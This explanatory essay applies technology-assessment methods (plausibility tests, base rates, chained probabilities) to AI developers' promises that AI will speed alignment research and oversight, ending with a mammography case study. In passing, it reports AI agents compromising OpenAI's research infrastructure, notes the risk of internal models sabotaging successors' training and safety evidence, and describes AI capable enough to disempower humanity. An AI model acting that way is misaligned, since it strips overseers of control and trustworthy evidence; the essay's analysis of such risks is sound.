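# Checking the safety benefits AI developers promise before deployment

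## What developers promise and why it is checked before deployment

Companies that develop advanced AI often justify building more capable systems partly by what those systems will do for safety. One recurring claim is that AI will speed up the research needed to make AI safe. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that one motive for its work was that "automated research could help us solve alignment". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that automation is increasingly important "to let safety research keep pace". The other recurring claim is that AI will help people oversee AI. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development work and "use AI to analyze" the logs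 for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems.

A safety promise is a public claim that a system not yet built or deployed will make AI or the world safer. Nobody can measure a benefit that does not exist yet, but people can check how well the claim fits what they know now. Developers of mammogram-reading software, self-driving cars and carbon removal made similar promises, and those technologies have been around long enough to have a track record.

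### The basic terms

Developers don't write a model line by line. They start with a very large set of numbers and adjust them repeatedly until the program does well on its training material. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed", and compared the study of its inner workings to neuroscience because researchers can find small mechanisms but cannot fully describe what the whole system does. An agent is a model that its developer has connected to tools, such as a computer for running code, so that it can work through a task over many steps without a person prompting each one.

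Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Some definitions of "alignment" are more ambitious than others. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* uses the word to mean getting a system to do what its user wants, so an AI that helps a scammer run a phishing attack counts as aligned with the scammer. Pachocki calls something close to this "goal alignment" and separates it from "value alignment", which is whether a system holds to principles such as honesty when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. When he writes about the long-term importance of alignment, he means value alignment. A promise to help "solve alignment" is therefore far more ambitious in Pachocki's sense than in Transformer's.

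Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI on work that humans cannot reliably judge unaided. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow, so a reviewer cannot tell whether the code does what anyone wanted. The usual idea is to give the reviewer an AI assistant that reads everything and flags the parts a person should check. Anthropic already runs a modest version of this on its own code. It estimated in *When AI builds itself* that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

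For safety promises, deployment includes a company's use of its own system, which usually comes before a product launch. An AI that does alignment research would do it inside the laboratory, and its developer might never sell it. Anthropic's policy treats systems used heavily within AI companies as the most likely near-term source of sabotage risk, because they have the opportunity to manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence people use to judge safety. Anthropic's risk reports therefore have to cover, at a minimum, any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

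By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. On July 20, the company had temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had called it obvious that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people) without being able to align and control them. If deployment meant only release to customers, a company could follow that rule while a superintelligent system it could not align and control ran its research department.

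### From the promise to the decision to build

Safety promises matter more because developers use them to support decisions, not just for publicity. OpenAI lists help with alignment among its "reasons to develop useful automated research capabilities". Pachocki considers the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Anthropic's policy requires every risk report to explain whether, and why, the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic defends going ahead partly by arguing that competitors pose similar risks, it must also describe the benefits of advancing, which may include its ability to contribute to safety research. A developer can therefore weigh a hoped-for safety gain against a risk that already exists.

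Developers seldom write the argument out in full. Put together from its parts, it runs roughly like this:

1. Present methods of aligning and monitoring AI are not good enough for systems much more capable than today's. (A claim about the present.)
2. Someone will build such systems soon, whatever this developer does. (Forecast.)
3. Human researchers with today's tools will not improve the methods in time. (Forecast.)
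4. A more capable system will improve them, by doing alignment research or by helping people oversee other AI. (Forecast.)
5. People will be able to tell whether that system's work is sound. (Forecast.)
6. The safety it adds will outweigh the danger it adds. (Forecast.)
7. A developer ought to take whichever course leaves the world safer. (A value judgement.)

Therefore the developer should build the more capable system now.

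Neither OpenAI nor Pachocki goes as far as that conclusion. OpenAI wrote that its reasons do not settle whether it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Pachocki warned against letting the need for defences become "an excuse for recklessness". Still, five of the seven premises are forecasts, and the conclusion depends on all of them.

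The claim about the present is the least disputed. Pachocki believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. That is a reason to want a capable assistant and to worry about how it will behave.

Whether human researchers would run out of time is more contentious. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer of the fear that humanity will get "left in the dust" without AI doing safety work. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, whereas today's are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This gives some support to the view that building capable systems helps safety, though it concerns models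 that researchers study rather than models that do the research. But Amodei concludes that development should slow down, because an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if used well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again called for a slower pace but rejected a full stop, and described AI as likely to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI. So someone can believe that capable AI will help with safety without believing that the next model should come as soon as possible.

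The forecast that people will be able to trust the new system's work faces a circular problem. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic whom Transformer quotes, points out that AI capable and empowered enough to help meaningfully with safety would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so it must already be substantially aligned before it helps. Supporters of handing the work over in stages hope to avoid this problem. The alignment researchers Transformer's reporter asked knew of no test for deciding whether a model is ready for alignment research.

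Another question is whether the added safety outweighs the added danger. Cotton-Barratt (2026) notes in *Three types of automated alignment work* that the abilities an AI needs to run alignment experiments overlap very heavily with those it needs to make AI more capable. Suppose a new system makes both kinds of research five times as fast. Alignment researchers then finish in a fifth of the time, but the dangerous system they were preparing for also arrives in a fifth of the time, and legislatures and courts work no faster. AI could therefore accelerate alignment research without delivering the promised safety benefit, which requires alignment research to speed up more than capabilities research does.

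The argument is also hard to refute. If the benefit depends on a system that does not exist yet, a developer can always attribute disappointing results to today's systems being too weak. It is therefore worth identifying exactly what kind of statement the developer has made.

### Promises, goals, forecasts, commitments and results

OpenAI's sentence about solving alignment is a promise in the sense used here, though a cautious one. It uses the word "could" and gives no date or probability, so it is hard to say what would count as failure.

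A goal is something a developer is trying to achieve, so a developer that misses one has not broken a promise. In July 2023 OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, and said it was not guaranteed to succeed.

A commitment concerns the developer's own conduct. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. An outsider with access to the records could check whether it did, but a company could keep such a commitment in full without producing the hoped-for benefit.

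Developers can also rewrite their commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It now also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the change, notes that Anthropic explicitly says these goals are not hard commitments, though the company accepts that falling short would reflect poorly on it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of the goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than making them work.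 Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

A forecast does not commit anyone to an outcome. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there is a better than 60 percent chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. If this does not happen, Clark was not necessarily wrong, because his forecast allowed for that possibility. The forecast also does not include a judgment about whether this would be good.

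A demonstrated result is one that has already occurred under conditions someone can describe. In Anthropic's study of April 2026, AI agents worked on a problem in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The agents recovered 97 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers had recovered 23 percent. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents' result is real, but concluding from it that "AI will accelerate alignment research" still requires an inference about other problems and larger models.

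Capability goals are easy to confuse with safety promises. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both are capability goals. The safety promise is the further claim that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". OpenAI could meet its 2028 goal without settling whether that claim is true.

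### The timing problem

Waiting to see how a technology turns out can make it harder to change, as the British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its consequences to say what to change. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but other technologies had grown up around the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too.

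The difficulty Collingridge described for harms also applies to promised benefits. Before a developer deploys an automated alignment researcher, it can still decide not to, but it has little evidence that the system will help. After a year of use, it will have much better evidence, but it will also have arranged its work around the system, which makes the decision harder to reverse.

With AI, the time between too early and too late may also be short. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used them daily, in amounts that would cost more than $600 a day at public prices. Attendance fell at sessions where staff helped researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

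OpenAI's attempts at control that summer fit Collingridge's description fairly well. The company did pause one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. But when it placed security restrictions on its Astra model in August, the computing power allotted to Astra-class training fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. Increases for other models made up about 85 percent of that drop, so the total amount of training hardly changed.

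Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling also stress his advice to keep several technical options open so that nobody comes to depend on one. They criticise the tendency in European innovation policy to start with a technology already under way and then look for problems it might solve. Starting with the problem of AI safety instead would mean comparing the more capable system with other uses of the same time and money, including a slower schedule.

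Croy thinks the remedy is incomplete. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of which mistakes are likely and how bad they would be, so some prediction is unavoidable. For example, people in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have decided how much to spend on monitoring it. Croy adds, more hopefully, that total ignorance is rare. The consequences of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car had been in 1908. An automated alignment researcher is newer than an electric car, but its developers already have weaker agents to test on narrower problems.

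## How technology assessment tests a promised benefit

Technology assessment is the study of what a new technology may do to society. People who practise it mostly advise parliaments, ministries and other public bodies that have to decide about a technology early, while it is still easy to change. Often the product does not exist yet, so they have to work from press releases, funding proposals and interviews, and they need a way to judge how much of this material to believe.

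In *Assessing Expectations* (2011), Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink proposed a method for testing whether a promise is plausible, which roughly means how well a claim about the future stands up to what people know now. They wrote for ethicists, but the method suits anyone who has to make a decision based on a promise. Calling a claim "plausible" is stronger than calling it "possible", because almost anything is possible, but weaker than calling it "70 percent likely", because nobody has measured a probability.

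### One promise, three claims

The paper's example is a chip for testing male fertility at home. The University of Twente in the Netherlands, where two of the three authors worked, announced it in February 2010. The university wrote that more than 10,000 Dutch couples a year sought help because they could not have children, and that the first step was usually a sperm test that needed a specialised laboratory and often two to five repeats. The chip would let a man do the test in private and make the diagnosis more reliable, and the researchers thought it could also save health insurers money. The device would tell the user only that the test had worked, and his gynaecologist would give him the result.

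Lucivero and colleagues separate three claims that an announcement like this runs together:

- The feasibility claim is that the technology will work as its developers describe. Here, the chip measures sperm quality accurately.
- The usability claim is that people and institutions will use it in the way the benefit requires. Men will do the test properly at home, and gynaecologists will accept the reading.
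- The desirability claim is that the result will be good on balance, and for particular people. Patients will have more privacy, doctors better diagnoses and insurers lower costs.

The promise fails if any of these fails, and someone who can judge one may be unable to judge the others. For example, an engineer may know whether the chip can count cells but have no idea how a fertility clinic runs day to day.

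To test whether a promised benefit is feasible, Lucivero and colleagues recommend reading the technical journals and visiting the laboratory, as well as asking the scientists. Many feasibility claims by scientists have come to nothing, and scientists who speak in public often need support and funding. In journals and laboratories, researchers have to convince colleagues who know the weak points.

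Sperm cells flow through a narrow channel in the chip, under a pair of electrodes, and each passing cell briefly changes the electrical resistance, which produces a peak in the signal. Counting the peaks gives the number of cells in the sample. The researchers added tiny balls to the fluid and showed that the chip could tell them from sperm, which is decent evidence that it can count sperm cells. But the cells' movement and shape also matter for fertility, and the university's announcement left both to further research. The researchers did not think the chip was accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests, or to give a usable result from one measurement. Users would therefore still need to repeat the test, which was one of the nuisances described at the start of the announcement.

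Usability has to be tested differently. Developers always have some idea of how people will use their device, but they rarely write it down. Lucivero and colleagues suggest writing it out step by step: how a man gets the chip, what he does with it at home, in what order and how many times, what the gynaecologist does when he brings it in, and when she trusts the reading. The assessor then asks gynaecologists, nurses, laboratory chemists and patients, in interviews or workshops, where the plan would fail. They may know that a step is impossible, or that it would need a change in the law or in how clinics get paid. They may also think of uses the developers hadn't considered, such as checking a bull's fertility before a sale.

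The desirability claim looks the safest of the three because few people oppose privacy or cheaper health care, but assessors can test it by asking what those words mean to different people. Engineers might value the chip for its accuracy, doctors for the control it leaves them over the result, and patients because they can take it home. These preferences can conflict, as when a patient wants to skip further appointments but his doctor feels responsible for checking the test. In the announced design, a man tests himself alone but has to hear the result from somebody else, so the process is less private than it seems. People might also not consider the device user-friendly if he had to test himself constantly for a month.

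Values can also change along with the technology. The contraceptive pill separated sex from procreation, which weakened one of the main reasons people gave for condemning homosexuality. Mobile phones changed what people mean by being available. Lucivero and colleagues conclude that developers speculate too much about what a device will do and too little about how people will come to judge it. They call the usual desirability claims conservative because developers are judging a changed future by today's morals.

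They raise most of these points as questions to ask people, and they say explicitly that they are not offering a complete methodology. The chip example shows how to examine a promised benefit part by part, but it isn't evidence that people who do this make better predictions.

The same three-part division applies to the argument for building more capable AI in the name of safety. The feasibility claim is that a more capable system will do useful alignment research. The usability claim is that people will be able to tell whether its work is sound, and will act on it. The desirability claim is that the added safety will outweigh the added danger. This last claim depends on who becomes safer, since a system might make a company's products safer for its customers while making the race between companies more dangerous for everyone else.

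### From "if" to "then"

Lucivero and colleagues were responding to a complaint about ethicists that Nordmann (2007) made in *If and Then*. Nordmann described a pattern in debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. A speaker begins with a possible development ("if we can connect brains directly to machines") and goes on to a consequence that needs attention now ("then machines will read our thoughts, and we must protect our privacy"). People then forget that the development was only a possibility and argue about the consequence as though it were on its way.

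Nordmann's most extreme example concerns immortality. If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some advocates go further and accuse anyone who doubts the research today of being complicit in murder, which turns a remote possibility into a duty to fund the research.

Nordmann accepts conditional sentences in general. He gives the example of the statement that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. People who hear this ask whether the trend will continue and whether anything can stop it. Those are questions about the present that people can investigate, and the fallacy is to skip them.

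Steps in an argument are easy to skip when "possible" has several meanings. Nordmann separates physical possibility, which is anything that does not contradict the laws of nature, from technical possibility, which is what humans can build. His later paper *(Im)Plausibility2* turns this distinction into a ladder, in which each rung adds a condition to the ones below it. Most of his examples meet the conditions for one rung but not the next.

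| Rung | What it requires | An example that gets no further |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | No contradiction in thought | A perpetual-motion machine |
| Physically possible | No conflict with the laws of nature | Time travel |
| Technically possible | Within human ability and the conditions on this planet | A hydrogen economy, for as long as making the hydrogen takes more energy than it gives back |
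| Feasible | Fits existing infrastructure, budgets, time, law and social acceptance, and does not defeat its own purpose | Public transport by horse-drawn bus |
| Plausible | People can readily imagine it in the world as it is, and would not be terribly surprised to see it | A hazard that experts take seriously but consider unlikely |

Nordmann's "feasible" covers more than what Lucivero and colleagues call a feasibility claim. It includes money, law and public acceptance, which they would mostly count under usability. Probability comes above plausibility on his ladder because there is no point in asking how likely something is before deciding it is a serious candidate.

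An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human help. Agents already run such experiments on narrow problems, so the disagreement is not about physical possibility but about whether the system can pass more demanding tests. A developer who shows only that it breaks no known limit has therefore settled very little.

Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, called for "reality checks" on claims about new technologies and for more discussion of the quality of promises. In one of their two examples, brain implants, ethicists who worried about mind-reading assumed that linguistics, cognitive psychology and neurophysiology would advance as fast as sensors had, although those fields usually move much more slowly. The ethicists also overlooked the brain's ability to reorganise itself around an implant, which makes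 it hard to predict how the two will behave together. Few people were discussing deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could alter their moods and even their personalities.

The other example is medical diagnosis, where proponents of nanotechnology promised doctors far more data about each patient. The data do not improve a diagnosis until researchers have shown which measurements go with which diseases, and experience with genetic data suggested that this would take many years. A component can therefore do everything its makers say without yet delivering the benefit, because the benefit also depends on separate research that nobody has promised to finish.

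Nordmann and Rip also observed that hardly any institution existed to carry out reality checks or hold people to their claims. A project at Arizona State University suggests what such an institution might do. In *Negotiating Plausibility*, Selin reports that the project's staff wrote ten short descriptions of future products, including a chip in the skull that would feed information to the brain while its owner rested, and a drug in a prisoner's body that a radio signal would activate if he crossed a boundary. Scientists from the relevant fields looked for technical errors and suggested better ways to achieve the same function. They also supplied search terms, which colleagues at Georgia Tech ran against 4,700 publications to see who was already working on the parts. Then they drew up a roadmap for each product, listing the obstacles in order with an estimated date for overcoming each one.

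The roadmap is probably the most useful of these because it lists dated obstacles that other people can check in three years, whereas people asked only "Is this possible?" are inclined to say yes. The literature search is weaker evidence because it shows that researchers are trying, not that they will succeed. Selin also had great trouble getting scientists to attend, and most of those who came to the later workshops already knew the centre or had worked on science policy, so they were not representative of sceptics. She defends the procedure by comparing it with the normal one, in which a single expert predicts what more funding for their own field will do for society.

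Hopster argues in *Future value change* that a future scenario needs some positive support, such as a mechanism that scientists understand or a precedent, to count as a realistic possibility. It is not enough that current knowledge leaves the scenario open, because current knowledge does not strictly exclude even a world in which people value only the pleasure of scratching their knees. Hopster was writing about how moral values may change, but the standard also works well for the benefits AI developers promise. Under it, a developer has to give a reason to believe the benefit will occur, and cannot rely on the fact that nobody has disproved it.

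### Objections to checking the future

In *Technikzukünfte als Medium von Zukunftsdebatten und Technikgestaltung*, a collection of essays on imagined technological futures, Grunwald (2012) defended early speculation against Nordmann and Rip. Lucivero and colleagues report that he had already rejected the term "reality check" as misleading. He argues mainly that nobody knows in advance which worries will turn out to be idle, and that a society that deals only with pressing problems may miss the start of a serious one.

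One of Nordmann's own examples now supports Grunwald. In 2007 Nordmann listed, among the worries that ran ahead of the facts, the idea that criminal law would have to change because machines would act more and more on their own. No court has tried a machine, but the premise that machines would act more on their own has largely come true, as OpenAI found when its agents compromised its research infrastructure. Early thinking about responsibility for what machines do was therefore worthwhile.

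Grunwald is less convincing on resources. Nordmann and Rip had argued that attention is scarce, so time spent on mind-reading implants is taken away from real problems. Grunwald replied that speculative topics had increased the total attention available by drawing in philosophers who would never otherwise have worked on nanotechnology. That may well be true of philosophers, but it is harder to believe that speculative topics would also increase a company's computing power or a regulator's staff.

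The two sides disagree less on the main point than they seem to. Grunwald accepts that a conclusion about the possible effects of products that might exist if research goes a certain way is often no better supported than its opposite. He wants procedures for judging how speculative a claim is. He allows speculation about technology if people first clarify what kind of knowledge it rests on. He thinks such speculation prepares concepts for later debates but should not be used to decide what to do now. Developers who use a safety promise to help justify training the next model are already putting it to practical use, so by Grunwald's standard the promise needs firmer support than a thought experiment does.

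Lucivero and colleagues have their own doubt about reality checks, which is that a statement about the future cannot be compared with reality until the future arrives. They therefore borrow from the theory of rhetoric and call a statement plausible when a particular audience finds it credible. But if plausibility depends only on what an audience will accept, skilled publicity can make a promise plausible.

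An assessor can test a promised benefit by putting the same claim to engineers, users, critics and outsiders, and by bringing in the history of similar technologies, which most audiences don't know. When the groups disagree, it is usually because one of them has made an assumption without noticing. Several groups can still share a mistake, so it seems better to treat their agreement as a clue and keep asking what evidence supports it.

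Nordmann is more pessimistic in his later paper. Judging what is plausible in today's world can already be hard. Judging an event in a future world that differs from ours in some important way requires judging both how plausible it is that this world will come about and how plausible the event would be within it. He calls this "plausibility squared". For example, arresting people before they commit crimes makes good sense in a world where the police can read minds, but it is a poor forecast because that world is so doubtful. He thinks that expert panels and foresight exercises cannot settle such claims, and that people who argue over them are really trying to persuade one another about what to take seriously.

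He proposes taking the future out of the statement in one of two ways. The first is to treat the imagined world as imaginary and ask whether it would be attractive enough to justify research now. The second is to restate the claim as an extension of something already under way, with no leap in between. He writes that many claims would not survive this second treatment, "and perhaps none should".

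Promises about superintelligent AI doing safety work are a clear case of plausibility squared, because they depend both on such a system existing and on what it would then do. Taking the future out would leave questions about what today's agents can do, how often their results hold up, and how people check them. But developers expect the next systems to differ from today's in exactly the respects that matter, and a fast enough trend can change the world greatly without any sudden jump. Nordmann's rule therefore guards against fantasy but handles rapid change badly. A developer who follows it must still say which part of a promise rests on present evidence.

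Grunwald and his colleagues in Karlsruhe developed vision assessment as another way to deal with technologies that exist mainly as ideas. The assessor collects the circulating visions of a technology, analyses their content and strategic role in the debate, identifies the values they contain, and studies how they already affect society.

Karafyllis (2009), in *Facts or Fiction?*, thinks vision assessment proceeds in the wrong order. In her reading, it rests on the assumption that people can judge whether a technology is desirable without sound knowledge of whether it is feasible. It can end up measuring whether the public accepts a technology before anyone has shown that it works or asked whether the public ought to accept it. She also objects to the method's reliance on expert interviews and the media, because scientists and journalists both have something to promote. While assessors of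 nanotechnology were studying visions, companies were already selling cosmetics containing nanoparticles that no one had assessed.

Her criticism holds for any attempt to settle desirability first, but it is weaker against a method that assesses feasibility separately, as Lucivero and colleagues do. She still sees one use for vision assessment, which is finding out who is setting the agenda and who is paying for it.

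### Who is speaking, and to whom

The sociology of expectations studies how promises about technology affect the present, whether or not they later come true. *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures* (Lösch, Böhle and colleagues, 2019) lists some of these effects. An imagined future can attract attention, motivate people to work on it, influence funding and regulation, and make a decision look legitimate. It can also make one option seem inevitable, so that people stop discussing the alternatives.

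Some promises help to bring about what they predict. The computer industry used Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, as a schedule for its own work, and Nordmann attributes part of the law's success to this. Other promises gain unearned credibility when people seriously debate a technology's dangers, because the debate implies that the technology will work. Governments paid ethicists to assess nanotechnology before anyone had properly defined it, and Karafyllis remarks that the more they wrote, the more it seemed to exist already. Nordmann and Rip noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical study of it.

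An assessor asks who is making the promise, to whom and why. The Twente announcement addressed the general public and stressed that the chip was portable and reliable. It mentioned the unsolved problems together with the plan for solving them, which can make difficulties sound like progress. None of that is dishonest, but a paper for specialists would have focused on other things, such as working with minute quantities of fluid. An assessor learns a lot by comparing the two.

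Promising a safety benefit can win a developer permission as well as money. If regulators, employees and the public believe that the next model will help make AI safe, they have less reason to oppose training it. This motive doesn't make the claim false, and the developer knows more about the system than anyone else. But independent evidence is most valuable where the developer has such a motive, and statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. For example, Pachocki's warning that alignment research is not ready for much more scaling is awkward for OpenAI. Even that warning should be treated with some caution, because it also supports the case for building an AI that could help.

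### How often similar promises came true

All the methods so far involve studying one promise closely. A different approach is to ignore most of the details and find the base rate, which is the share of similar promises that have come true.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of comparing a project with similar past ones when his own team misjudged its schedule, as he and Dan Lovallo described in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). The team was writing a school curriculum in Israel on judgement and decision-making, and its members' estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how other groups had done at the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. The expert had known this when he made his own optimistic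 estimate but had not thought to use it. The team took eight years, and hardly anyone used the curriculum. In the terms of Lucivero and colleagues, the curriculum proved feasible but the usability claim failed.

Kahneman and Lovallo call a forecast based on the details of the case the inside view, and a forecast based on the record of similar cases the outside view. The inside view tends to be optimistic because people imagine the steps of their plan but cannot imagine all the ways it might go wrong. The outside view includes such setbacks without anyone having to imagine them, because they affected the results of the similar cases.

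Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster first picks a group of past projects, wide enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new one. The forecaster then finds the spread of outcomes in that group, such as how far each project went over budget, places the new project in that spread, and corrects the planners' estimate. The size of the correction depends on how much risk of an overrun the people paying for the project will accept.

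It is hard to choose which group of past projects to compare a new one with. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found average cost overruns of about 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Suppose planners expect a road tunnel to cost £100 million. Based on the average for roads, it will probably cost about £120 million, but based on the average for bridges and tunnels, it will probably cost about £134 million. The project belongs to both groups, and the averages don't show which matters more.

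The closest thing to a proper count of how often scientific promises are fulfilled comes from medicine. *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) followed 101 papers, published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By late 2002, 27 of the promises had led to at least one published randomised trial, and 19 to at least one trial with a favourable result. Regulators had licensed five for clinical use, and doctors were using one of those five widely.

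The base rate depends on what counts as success. It is 19 percent for a favourable trial, 5 percent for a licence and 1 percent for wide use. A favourable trial mostly supports the feasibility claim, whereas wide use also requires the usability claim to come true, and the drop from 19 to 1 percent suggests how much can go wrong between the two. The base rate depends just as much on the comparison group. About one in five of all 101 promises got a favourable trial, but among the 27 that reached a trial, 19 did, or 70 percent. Someone with a new laboratory finding should use the lower figure, and someone whose treatment is about to enter a trial can fairly use the higher one.

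With only five successes out of 101, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 11 percent. Twenty years may also be too short for some of the ideas, and medicine has stricter rules about testing than most fields.

People who disagree about AI often disagree about the comparison group without saying so. A sceptic can group automated alignment research with the 101 papers, as a much-publicised promise from people close to the work. An optimist can group it with recent AI capability goals, such as the "research intern" that OpenAI said it had achieved in September 2026. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they bear on different claims. A record of meeting capability goals is good evidence for feasibility, but little evidence about whether people will be able to check the work or whether the world will be safer afterwards. For those claims, older technologies with a full history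 may be a better guide.

Base rates are also useful only if the future resembles the past in relevant ways. Lucivero and colleagues warn that history cannot prove a claim about the future plausible or implausible, though it can correct a one-sided view. An assessor can sensibly start with the base rate, then adjust it up or down using evidence about the particular case. If similar promises came true 5 percent of the time, a developer who wants to start at 90 percent should be able to explain what is different about this one.

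### Promises that come in chains

Many promises need several things to go right in turn. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that a developer promises to make AI safer by automating alignment research, and that this requires four steps:

1. The developer builds a system that can run alignment experiments with little human help.
2. Researchers can tell its sound results from its unsound ones.
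3. The developer changes its newest models in line with the sound results before using them.
4. Those changes remove more danger than the new system adds.

Give each step a 70 percent chance, provided that the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that all four succeed is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.2401,

or about 24 percent. Every step is more likely than not, and the promise as a whole will probably fail. People tend to miss this because a detailed story sounds more convincing with each step added to it, although every addition is one more thing that can go wrong. The answer is also sensitive to the inputs. At 80 percent a step it comes to 41 percent, and at 60 percent a step to 13 percent.

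The arithmetic is correct but easy to misuse, most commonly by leaving out the condition "provided that the steps before it have succeeded". Success at one step often makes success at the next more likely. A laboratory that can build a reliable automated researcher probably also has good ways of checking one, so the chance of step 2 given step 1 may be well above the estimate for step 2 on its own. If the four figures of 70 percent were estimated without that condition, the chance that all four steps succeed could be anywhere from zero to 70 percent, depending on how the steps are related.

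Multiplying the probabilities of each step also gives only the chance that the benefit arrives by the route described. Alignment research might improve through better tools for human researchers even if full automation never works. If two independent routes each have a 24 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.76 × 0.76, or about 42 percent.

A critic can make any promise look hopeless by dividing it into more steps. Eight steps at 70 percent each give a combined probability of less than 6 percent. Extra steps that are nearly certain should get 99 percent and hardly change the result, but people are reluctant to give probabilities that high, so multiplying their estimates makes the total too low. Steps may also partly succeed, as step 2 does if researchers catch most but not all of a system's unsound results.

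If no one has measured the probabilities of the steps leading to a promised benefit, the final figure calculated from them deserves little trust. Writing out the steps is still useful because it shows which one has the least evidence. Developers tend to say the most about the first step, which is the one they are working on.

### The questions to ask of each case

Anyone can apply these methods by asking five questions about a promised benefit, whether the technology is a mammogram reader or an automated alignment researcher.

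1. What did the developer promise? This means separating the feasibility, usability and desirability claims, and asking who was supposed to benefit.
2. By when? A promise without a date can always come true later.
3. On what evidence? A known mechanism, a precedent and a record of similar promises all count, and so does knowing what audience the developer was trying to convince.
4. Who judged the result? It matters whether they had a stake in the answer, and whether they measured the benefit itself or a proxy, meaning something easier to measure that stands in for it.
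5. What happened? The answer can differ for each of the three claims.

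## Computer reading of mammograms, 1998 to 2026

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Screening programmes take mammograms of large numbers of women without symptoms. Radiologists find a cancer in only about four or five of every thousand, and they miss some cancers. In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved a machine called ImageChecker for catching cancers that radiologists overlook. The FDA (1998) announced that the machine had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88.

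### The promise of 1998

ImageChecker was an early example of computer-aided detection, or CAD. A laser scanned the X-ray film into a computer, which looked for patterns typical of cancer, such as tiny specks of calcium, and marked them on a screen. The radiologist, who made every decision, first read the film without the marks, then switched them on and looked again at those places.

The FDA estimated that screening missed 20 cancers for every 80 it found. Ten of those 20 looked benign, and radiologists had overlooked the signs of the other ten. The number found would rise from 80 to 88 if the software marked about eight of the ten overlooked cancers and the radiologist acted on every one of those marks. This combines a feasibility claim about the software with a usability claim about the radiologist that is easy to miss.

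The published evidence mostly concerned the software. The FDA relied on clinical studies by the manufacturer, R2 Technology, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne et al., 2000) describes one of the studies that supported the approval. The researchers collected 1,083 cancers that screening had found and, for 427 of them, the woman's previous mammogram. Panels of radiologists read the earlier films without knowing the outcome and judged that 115 of them should have led to further tests. CAD correctly marked 89 of the 115, or 77 percent, so the researchers concluded that it "could have potentially helped" to reduce misses by that much. But nobody had observed how radiologists would respond to those 89 marks when they were mixed with the false ones.

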